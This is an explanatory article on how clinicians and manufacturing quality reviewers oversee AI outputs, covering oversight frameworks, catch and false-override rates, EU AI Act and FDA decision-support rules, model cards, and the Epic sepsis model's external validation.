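# Human oversight of AI outputs by end users in clinical care and regulated manufacturing

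## What overseeing an AI output requires of the user

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce the risk of harm. In hospitals and medicines factories, much of this falls to people who have other work to do, such as radiologists, nurses, line operators and quality reviewers. They are the system's end users, meaning they receive its outputs at work and act on them. Many of them work in a human-in-the-loop arrangement, where a person decides or approves before an AI output takes effect. Lawmakers also rely on human oversight, in the hope that someone will notice and correct the software's errors. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for high-risk systems.

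A radiologist on an emergency shift may open a head CT scan from a patient who has fallen and find that software has already flagged a suspected bleed inside the skull, moved the scan up the worklist and shaded the suspect region. The radiologist has to decide whether the bleed is real, write the report and perhaps ring the neurosurgeons. The software can flag a harmless calcification or miss a real bleed. Missing a bleed is worse, because a scan with no flag may also wait longer in the queue.

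Suppose the temperature on a line that fills vials with an injectable drug drifts out of range for a few minutes, and an AI system compares the record with earlier faults and rates the event as low risk. A quality reviewer must either accept the rating and close the fault with a note, or hold the batch and open an investigation. A bad batch could reach patients if the reviewer accepts a wrong rating, and good medicine is held up if the reviewer rejects a correct one.

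### The end user among the other overseers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. On this definition, a radiologist who happens to notice an incorrect flag has done something useful, but because oversight must be deliberate, a hospital has it only once it has given someone the job, trained them for it and set aside time for it in the working day.

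The same framework, which its authors tried out on head CT reading among other cases, divides the work of oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, the reporting radiologist checks single outputs and can ignore or override them before they do harm. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look at many cases together and can retrain the software, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it. In the compliance layer, regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies can demand corrections or withdraw approval.

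End users differ from others who oversee the AI mostly in the evidence they have. A radiologist sees one patient's images, earlier scans and clinical notes. It is almost impossible to tell from these that the software has been missing more bleeds since the hospital changed its scanning protocol. A safety team can see this in the monthly figures, but those come too late to help the patient in the scanner. Similarly, a factory reviewer knows the particular fault on the particular line, while a quality manager knows the pattern of ratings over a year. People at different layers of oversight therefore have to share information, and much of it starts with end users reporting what they overrode and why.

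End users also have to oversee a tool while using it. The layers in the framework are roles, and the radiologist fills two of them at once, making the diagnosis with the software's help and checking the software. For many experts this is a change of job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a way to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers. These were small workshops about grading, so they don't provide error rates for a hospital, but a busy radiology department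 could easily end up asking its radiologists to recheck everything in less time.

### Whose autonomy

Ethical guidance tends to treat the end user's position as a matter of human autonomy. The World Health Organization (WHO) made autonomy the first of six principles for AI in health in 2021, and the United Nations' telecommunication agency, the ITU, reissued the text a year later. In ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), autonomy means that humans "should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". It therefore requires that health workers have the information they need to use AI systems safely and effectively. Patients must understand the role of these systems in their care, and they keep their claims to privacy and informed consent.

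That list concerns the autonomy of two different people. The end user's autonomy is a professional's ability to reach their own judgement and act on it. Patient autonomy is the patient's say over their own body, care and data. Improving one does not improve the other. A radiologist may be entirely free to overrule the bleeding flag while the patient has no idea that software was involved. Or a patient may have read and signed a careful consent form, while the radiologist who receives the flag has forty scans waiting and no realistic chance of forming their own view. WHO wrote the principle for health care, but the professional's half of it applies readily to the quality reviewer, who is also there to exercise judgement.

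Professional autonomy can also erode even when users can still override the software. In guidance on large multi-modal models, which accept and produce text, images and other kinds of data, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) lists the degradation of clinicians' skills among the risks of using them for diagnosis. It also raises the broader concern that humans may lose their authority as sources of knowledge as people come to rely on plausible machine answers for it. A radiologist who no longer trusts their own reading of a scan is free to disagree with the software but has little basis for doing so.

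### Four conditions, and how each can fail

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four conditions for doing so reliably. There must be an action that would avert the harm (causal power). The person must know that the harm is coming and which action would stop it (epistemic access), be capable of carrying out that action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

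Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an option that gives no real causal power, such as a stop button that is broken or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If the quality reviewer can type "disagree" into a comment box but the batch-release software reads only the original rating, the reviewer is formally in the loop but the comment has no effect. The radiologist has full power over the report but may have none over the worklist, so if the software wrongly passes a scan as clear, the patient may wait an hour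 before the radiologist can correct it.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. The overseer needs a fair, though not perfect, grasp of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what they can do about it and what would happen if they did. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding the input can matter as much as understanding the output. For example, a reviewer will read a "low risk" rating quite differently after learning that the system never received the temperature log. Gaube and colleagues break epistemic access into three steps: the information has to be available, the person has to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. Each step can fail separately. The radiologist's software may perform poorly on patients who have had brain surgery, but that fact may be in a manual nobody on the shift has opened. A warning may be on the screen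 but too small to notice. Or the radiologist may see a bleeding probability of 90 per cent and accept it as accurate, even though the software's scores are usually too high.

The third condition, self-control, means that the person can decide on any of the actions open to them and follow through. This is mostly not a demand on character. Exhaustion and boredom both take that ability away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. A reviewer who has accepted two hundred sound ratings in a row is in much the same state, and so, for other reasons, is a radiologist at the end of a night of interruptions. Telling either of them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help much if the job itself drains their attention.

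Fitting intentions are the condition that managers can most easily undermine by accident. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Bad will is the obvious way to fail this condition, but Sterz and colleagues also point to role conflicts, where the overseer has another goal that conflicts with overseeing the system. A quality reviewer who answers for release dates as well as product quality has a reason to favor low ratings. Paperwork can have the same effect. If the plant requires a written justification for rejecting a rating but not for accepting one, a reviewer who has a doubt but no polished argument may accept the rating.

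On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A hospital that names a radiologist as the responsible person does not make them morally responsible if they lack the information or the power to prevent the error, though they may still be legally responsible. A little experimental evidence supports the connection, at least in how people experience it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings concern how people see their own part, and we can infer little from them about whether those with a choice would have caught more errors.

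The four conditions can be criticized as vague because they don't specify, for example, how much knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, since operating a stop button and making a diagnosis require different things. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. That is reasonable for a conceptual paper, but a hospital could conclude in good faith that it meets all four conditions and still have radiologists who miss most of the software's mistakes. Finding out would require counting the mistakes they catch and miss.

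### What to count

What to count depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: a person intervenes on wrong outputs and trusts sound ones, up to the point where person and system together do better than either alone.

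Even handover can require the user to notice a failure. If a head scan never reaches the AI server, no flag appears, and the radiologist has to realise that this is because the software never analysed the scan, not because it analysed the scan and found nothing.

Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, makes it harder for users to detect errors. They may follow wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. A radiologist makes the first mistake by reporting a bleed because the software shaded a calcification, and the second by skimming an unflagged scan and overlooking a real bleed. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely with a system that works well, because it is then rational for users to spend their attention elsewhere. Researchers have studied in experiments when over-reliance happens and how severe it is.

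Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. An overseer can fail by being too suspicious or too trusting, so a review has four possible outcomes: accepting or rejecting a correct output, and accepting or rejecting a wrong one.

| | User keeps the output | User changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is correct** | Correct acceptance: a real bleed stays in the report | False override: the radiologist dismisses a real bleed |
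| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error: a calcification goes into the report as a bleed | Catch: the radiologist recognises the calcification |

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the user notices and corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the user changes to a wrong answer. With a yes-or-no question such as "is there a bleed?", changing a wrong output always makes it right. With a rating of low, medium or high, the user may change one wrong answer into another, which does not count as a catch.

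An invented example shows why both rates are needed. Suppose the software reads 1,000 head scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist with a catch rate of 60 per cent corrects 30 of them and leaves 20. If the same radiologist wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, that adds 19 new errors, for a total of 39, fewer than the software's original 50. At a false override rate of 4 per cent, the radiologist adds 38 errors, for a total of 58, and patients would have been better off, on average, without the review. If the software is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, review reduces the number of errors only when *e* × catch rate is larger than (1 − *e*) × false override rate. This comparison counts all errors equally, but dismissing a real bleed may kill the patient, while a false alarm may lead to a second look, so a department might sensibly accept a fair number of false alarms to avoid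 one missed bleed.

Neither rate appears in the records a hospital or factory is most likely to keep. A log can show that radiologists changed 49 outputs out of 1,000, but those changes could be 30 catches and 19 false overrides, or 19 catches and 30 false overrides. With the same software, the first split would leave 39 errors and the second 61. To tell them apart, someone needs to know the right answer for each scan, from a later scan, an operation or a second expert reading. Checking a quality reviewer's decisions can be harder still, because if the reviewer wrongly closes a fault as low risk, nobody investigates it, and evidence that the rating was wrong may never emerge.

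## What European and American rules say users must be able to see and do

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and requires the organisations that use those systems to appoint suitable people to do so. In the United States, Congress has exempted some medical software from regulation as a device if a clinician can independently check the basis of its recommendations. Neither European nor American law requires hospitals to count how often their radiologists catch software mistakes, though a hospital needs that count to know whether its radiologists are catching them.

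### What the provider has to hand over

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the safety laws in the Act's Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as hiring or policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, so software that flags bleeds on head CT scans will normally be high-risk. The company that sells the software is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

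The provider has to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, these must include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or endanger health. Where appropriate, the provider must add performance figures for particular groups of people, specifications for the input data, and information that helps the deployer interpret the output. The instructions also have to cover the oversight measures, maintenance and software updates, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs. For example, if the provider of the bleeding detector knows that it does badly on patients who have had brain surgery, the provider must disclose this in the instructions.

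All of this goes to the deployer. The instructions must be comprehensible "to deployers", and in a hospital the IT department or the head of radiology can receive and understand them on the hospital's behalf. Article 13 does not require that the radiologists who use the system be shown them.

Article 14 comes closer to that radiologist. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider can build them into the software, or specify them for the deployer to put in place, or both. And it must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are "enabled", "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

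- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, and this list covers two of them fairly well: knowing enough about the situation and having the power to change it. If the tool shades a region, the radiologist can disregard it by not reporting a bleed. For the worklist, "reverse" ought to mean that the radiologist can at least move a wrongly cleared scan back up the queue. But a provider could argue that this was not "appropriate and proportionate" for a tool of its kind, and the Act does not settle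 the point.

### What the deployer has to organise

The hospital's own duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and suspend its use. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

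Austria's communications regulator, RTR, likewise says that providers are responsible for the basic oversight tools and deployers then assign the people. None of the three articles places a duty on the radiologist personally. They also do little for patients. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them, but only for the sensitive uses in Annex III, so it does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

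"Authority" may be the most valuable word in Article 26. A hospital that let radiologists disagree with the software but still sent the software's original result to the neurosurgeons would struggle to argue that the radiologists had authority. "Support" could be just as valuable if it included enough time to look at the scan. But the Act defines neither word and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it sets no minimum number of minutes per scan or staff per shift. Deployers may be tempted to do very little. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

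### What "enabled" leaves unproved

Enabling a radiologist to catch errors doesn't guarantee that the radiologist will catch any. The gap between enabling oversight and achieving it is widest for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on machines, because the overseer needs only to be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify and will only add a paragraph about the bias to the manual. They argue that because Article 14 demands that people can oversee the system effectively, providers must find out whether their awareness measures work and should use measures that make over-reliance less likely. This stricter reading seems better, since a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does little for patients, but it remains an interpretation of the law.

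Even on the stricter reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. Awareness is a state of mind, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely show that automation bias influenced it. If a radiologist reports a harmless calcification as a bleed after the software has shaded it, they may have deferred to the software, or they may have misread the scan as they would have without it. Telling the two apart takes many decisions, and ideally an experiment in which the same people read similar scans with and without the software. Re-running a hospital's oversight as an experiment after an accident would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and check the time stamps in the logs for signs of inattention, such as a radiologist confirming forty flags in two minutes.

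People may also disagree about the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which a provider considers a system fair if it selects every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. If the system selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio is 75 per cent, and the system fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and European discrimination law does not reduce to such a ratio. Unless people agree on which outputs were wrong, nobody can show that an overseer wrongly accepted them. Hospitals have less of this problem because they can often find out later whether there was a bleed.

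The Act's duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But tiredness, workload, training and accountability also affect over-reliance, and the hospital controls most of these. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support plausibly implies a duty to deal with the causes it controls. They also propose that the technical standards that will set out the Act's requirements in detail should refer to current research on automation bias, so that the duty can change with the evidence.

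Article 14 does not mention false overrides, and a provider that wanted to look compliant might design its software to encourage doubt. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could reflect a deliberate preference for human error over machine control, but note that the deployer and the people affected would bear the harm. With the head CT software, the harm would come from radiologists dismissing real bleeds. A regulator that checked only for automation bias would miss these errors and might count the extra overrides as good oversight.

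### What changed in July 2026

None of the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For the sensitive uses in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and many of the national authorities were not yet in place. They did not change the wording of the three articles.

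Some systems may be exempt for much longer. The Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale. A company that sells one copy of its bleeding detector in July 2028 can therefore go on selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software made for publicly run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers tend to update medical software often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates regulators regard as significant.

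The Commission also gained the power to limit the application of specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including those on instructions for use and oversight design. It can do so where the law on medical devices or another Annex I product already gives equivalent protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The power does not extend to Article 26, which contains the hospital's duty to appoint competent people with authority.

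One duty that concerns users, the AI literacy requirement in Article 4, has applied since February 2025. It covers staff at all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. The original text required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they could. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, and the European Union has added that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and heavily burdened small ones. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that, in practice, the change lowers the legal risk for businesses when an individual turns out to know too little. The people who oversee high-risk systems will still need competence and training under Article 26, but that requirement will not apply to the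 bleeding detector for more than a year and a half.

A camera system that halts a vial-filling line when an operator reaches into it is a safety component of a machine, so it would have come directly under the Act's high-risk rules. But the new regulation moves machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including those on instructions and human oversight, and four other articles on matters such as quality management and incident reporting, but those four do not include Article 26. The factory may therefore have a machine that a person can oversee, but no matching duty under the AI Act to give that person training and authority.

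The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could matter greatly for injectable drugs, because a contaminated vial can kill a patient. But a program that reads temperature records and rates faults is probably outside the high-risk rules anyway, because it is neither a medical device nor part of a machine. The quality reviewer who uses it will have to rely on the rules on good manufacturing practice, for which the EU has drafted an annex on AI, Annex 22.

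### The American test

American law starts by asking whether the software is a medical device in the first place. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It removes some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the section in guidance of 29 January 2026, which replaced a version that was only three weeks old. The guidance is not binding. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

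1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
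4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The head CT software fails the first criterion because any software that analyses a medical image is a device, however well it explains its output. The FDA's examples include software that distinguishes a stroke caused by bleeding from one caused by a blockage. Using repeated readings can also disqualify software. A program can use a single laboratory glucose result, but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The remaining software mostly works from the patient's record, and its users must be health professionals, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. Software that makes recommendations to patients is still a device.

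The fourth criterion concerns human oversight. The FDA recommends four steps for meeting it, which include stating the software's intended use, users and patients. Developers should also identify the medical information the software needs as input and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it matters and how good it has to be.

They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. They should summarise the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, and describe the data well enough for the professional to judge whether it represents their own patients. They should also report the results of the validation studies so that the professional can see where performance is untested or varies a lot.

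Finally, the output should show what information the software has and lacks about the patient, for example that an input value was missing, corrupted or unexpected. This is probably the most useful item for someone about to act on a recommendation, because a validation study that finds a tool right for 95 per cent of patients can't show that today's recommendation ignored a missing potassium result. The FDA expects developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user, and says some may need to run usability tests to see whether their approach works.

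Software for a critical, time-sensitive task automatically fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations. An alarm that searches patient records for signs of sepsis is therefore a device, even if it doesn't use data from an image or a monitor. So is a program that predicts whether a patient will have a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but one that estimates the same patient's longer-term risk may not have to meet device requirements.

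Developers' lawyers dislike this rule. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. The complaint about the citation is fair, but the rule hardly depends on research into automation bias, because a doctor with thirty seconds to spare cannot read a validation study. Covington, another law firm, makes the more practical objection that the FDA has never said when a decision becomes time-critical. The examples suggest that 24 hours is too short, but they leave it unclear whether many hospital decisions qualify.

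### A tool that passes and a tool that fails

The FDA works through an example of software that lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease. It also describes a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. That tool fails the fourth criterion, even though it works from the written report and not from the image.

| What the professional needs | Kidney disease tool (passes) | Mammogram follow-up tool (fails) |
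|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The developer identifies the use, the users and the patients. The use is not urgent, and the users have the time and training to understand the guidelines behind it. | The developer identifies all of this too, and the use is not urgent. |
| Inputs | The developer identifies the inputs, such as the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics, and sets quality requirements so that the software can extract them from the record. | The professional cannot tell what the software takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report. |
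| Algorithm and validation | A plain-language account covers development and validation. It names the practice guidelines, which explain how experts developed them and which studies support them. | The professional learns that training used 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but not whether the validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity. |
| This patient | The output shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information was missing. | The output lists options without the key variables that influenced them. |

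If the kidney tool lists a treatment that surprises the specialist, the specialist can see which criterion the patient met, notice that the record the software used is missing last week's blood test, open the guideline and decide that the treatment is wrong for this patient. A user surprised by the mammogram tool's suggestion can only trust it or ignore it, even if the tool was trained on a large dataset.

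The kidney tool has an advantage because it applies a published guideline, in which experts have already written out the reasoning. The FDA's exemption can also cover other kinds of software. One example that qualifies ranks cancer drugs by analysing a database of clinical studies. To qualify, its developer has to provide the full study reports, summarise the strength of each study and identify the studies that best match the patient. A similar tool for depression does not qualify because its developer withholds the full reports and does not identify the best-matching studies.

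Software that fails the test is a device, so its developer has to meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The mammogram tool could still reach clinics this way, as image-reading software does. If the kidney tool passes and is not a device, the FDA does not review it as one before doctors start using it. Its users get more information about the basis for its advice, but they may also be the first people outside the company to check whether that advice is any good.

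### Single recommendations and language models

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the law as exempting software only if it offered a list of options. It considered a program that named a single diagnosis or treatment to be giving a directive, which made the program a device. The agency still reads the law this way, but since January 2026 it has said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will treat it as a device.

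There is a good case for the change. Covington points out that the old policy seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense, which was hard to reconcile with good clinical practice. Listing treatments that no competent doctor would choose doesn't give the doctor more control. The law firm Polsinelli, in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), also cites former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb's concern that the 2022 policy might lead developers to limit what their products could do, including products based on generative AI, to avoid costly regulation.

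Both firms also note that the FDA has not explained how to decide that only one option is appropriate. This matters because the doctor should often be the one judging whether there is a reasonable alternative. If the software wrongly rules out the second-best antibiotic, the doctor sees only one suggestion and has nothing to compare it with. The fourth criterion offers some protection, since the doctor must still be able to review the basis for the suggestion. But a doctor is more likely to do so if something on the screen indicates that there is a choice to make.

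Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the consequences. This is Covington's reading of the guidance, and it is more accurate than Cooley's, which describes such software as capable of being exempt. The software's legal position is therefore weaker than an exemption, because a later FDA could decide to enforce the criterion. The agency made this change without a formal comment period, so critics had no set occasion to object beforehand.

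The FDA has not said whether a large language model can meet the fourth criterion. Its guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of the approaches that a developer might have to summarise, and Covington notes that it gives no direct answer on medical chatbots for clinicians. A general chatbot would probably struggle to satisfy the four items. Its developer can state an intended use, but would find it difficult to specify the patients or exclude urgent cases if the model will answer any clinical question. Specifying the inputs is also difficult when users can type anything. It is harder still to describe an enormous collection of training text so that a doctor can judge whether it represents local patients.

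According to Polsinelli, the new wording suggests that a description of the algorithm's "general approach" may be enough, without a full account of the software's logic. The FDA still wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. A language model can write a convincing explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

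A narrower tool has a better chance of meeting the fourth criterion. For example, a language model might find the relevant kidney guideline, quote it, and set each of the patient's results beside the guideline condition it satisfies. The specialist could then check the match against the guideline without trusting the model's explanation of its own output, which is very close to the example that passes. The FDA also describes software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then revises and finalises. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software as long as it does not process the image and relies on well-understood and accepted sources. A language model could therefore plausibly meet the fourth criterion if its developer confines it to material that the user can check, but probably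 not if it answers from what it learned in training.

### Where the two approaches differ

The EU imposes oversight duties because a system is risky, while the US exempts software from device regulation because a professional can review its reasoning. In Europe, the provider of the head CT software will have to enable radiologists to interpret, override and reverse its output. In the US, the software is a device because it analyzes images, regardless of the fourth criterion, so what radiologists can see depends on the FDA's other requirements for devices. The kidney tool is exempt in the US because professionals can review its reasoning. In Europe it would very likely be a medical device, and being reviewable would not exempt it from any requirements.

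The American test is more precise about information. Article 13 mostly concerns the system in general, such as its accuracy and known weaknesses, and the provider gives that information to the hospital. The FDA asks for facts about the individual patient, including what is missing, and wants them shown to the user in the output. One could read the European duty to enable correct interpretation as requiring the same thing, but the text doesn't say so explicitly. The FDA also treats lack of time as decisive, while Article 14 does not mention time. A European hospital could argue that it met its duties even if a radiologist had every relevant fact on the screen but only ten seconds to read them, although a regulator could cite the "necessary support" language in Article 26 in response.

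Developers also have different reasons to comply. An American company that discloses its software's inputs and supporting studies may avoid device regulation altogether, which can save it money. But this exemption is open only to some kinds of software. Image-reading tools do not qualify, however well their makers explain the output, even though radiologists may need the explanation more than anyone.

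The European rules go further on the power to act. They cover overriding, reversing and stopping, and they require the deployer to give its overseers authority. The FDA's fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the professional to be able to review, and places no duty on the hospital. A hospital could buy the kidney tool, with every guideline and missing value on display, and then tell its nurses to follow the first option on the list unless a consultant agrees otherwise. The nurses could see that a recommendation was wrong, but the FDA's test would not help them change it.

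## What users are told about a system before they use it

A user who receives a hundred outputs a day cannot check them all thoroughly. Good documentation helps them choose which to check most closely by describing where the system tends to go wrong, though it won't show that a particular output is wrong. A radiologist who has read that the bleeding detector performs poorly after brain surgery can look again at an unflagged scan when part of the skull is missing. Developers often put such facts in a model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, test results and limits.

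Much of the information in a model card is of little use to the person acting on the output. The items below are useful because each could change what that person does. The examples are invented.

| Item | What the document might tell the user | What the user could do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The bleeding detector is for adults with a recent head injury. | Read a child's scan as if there were no software, and take no comfort from a missing flag. |
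| Training population | The fault-rating system learned from an older filling line. | Investigate more of the faults on the new line before accepting "low risk". |
| Results by subgroup | The detector finds 95 per cent of bleeds in patients under 60 but 80 per cent in those over 80. | Spend longer on unflagged scans of very old patients. |
| Known failures | The detector sometimes shades calcifications. | Rule out a calcification before ringing the neurosurgeons. |
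| Version and date | The provider replaced the model last month. | Stop relying on experience with the old one, and report odd outputs sooner. |

Users can also benefit from knowing who profits from a tool. Medicare, the American public insurer, is piloting AI in six states to screen requests for treatment, and it pays the vendors partly from the savings on denials. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payment scheme caused the refusals, but a reviewer who knew how the vendors were paid would have a good reason to check refusals first.

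### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

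An outside study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), measured a much lower AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12 per cent. Clinicians often recognized sepsis before the model did, and they gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged.

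Results outside Michigan varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external evaluations, so the model did slightly worse than chance in at least one analysis.

A nurse could see that many alerts were false alarms, but missed cases were much harder to see. If a doctor recognised sepsis without an alert, it looked like ordinary good care, so nobody on the ward had a reason to record a software error. The nurse also couldn't tell from an alert what had produced it. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for its poor performance. When a doctor suspects an infection and starts antibiotics, the score can rise, and a nurse may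 mistake the resulting alert for an independent second opinion when it partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion. One line in a model card could have warned the nurse about the antibiotics, but finding the share of missed cases required a study of the hospital's own patients.

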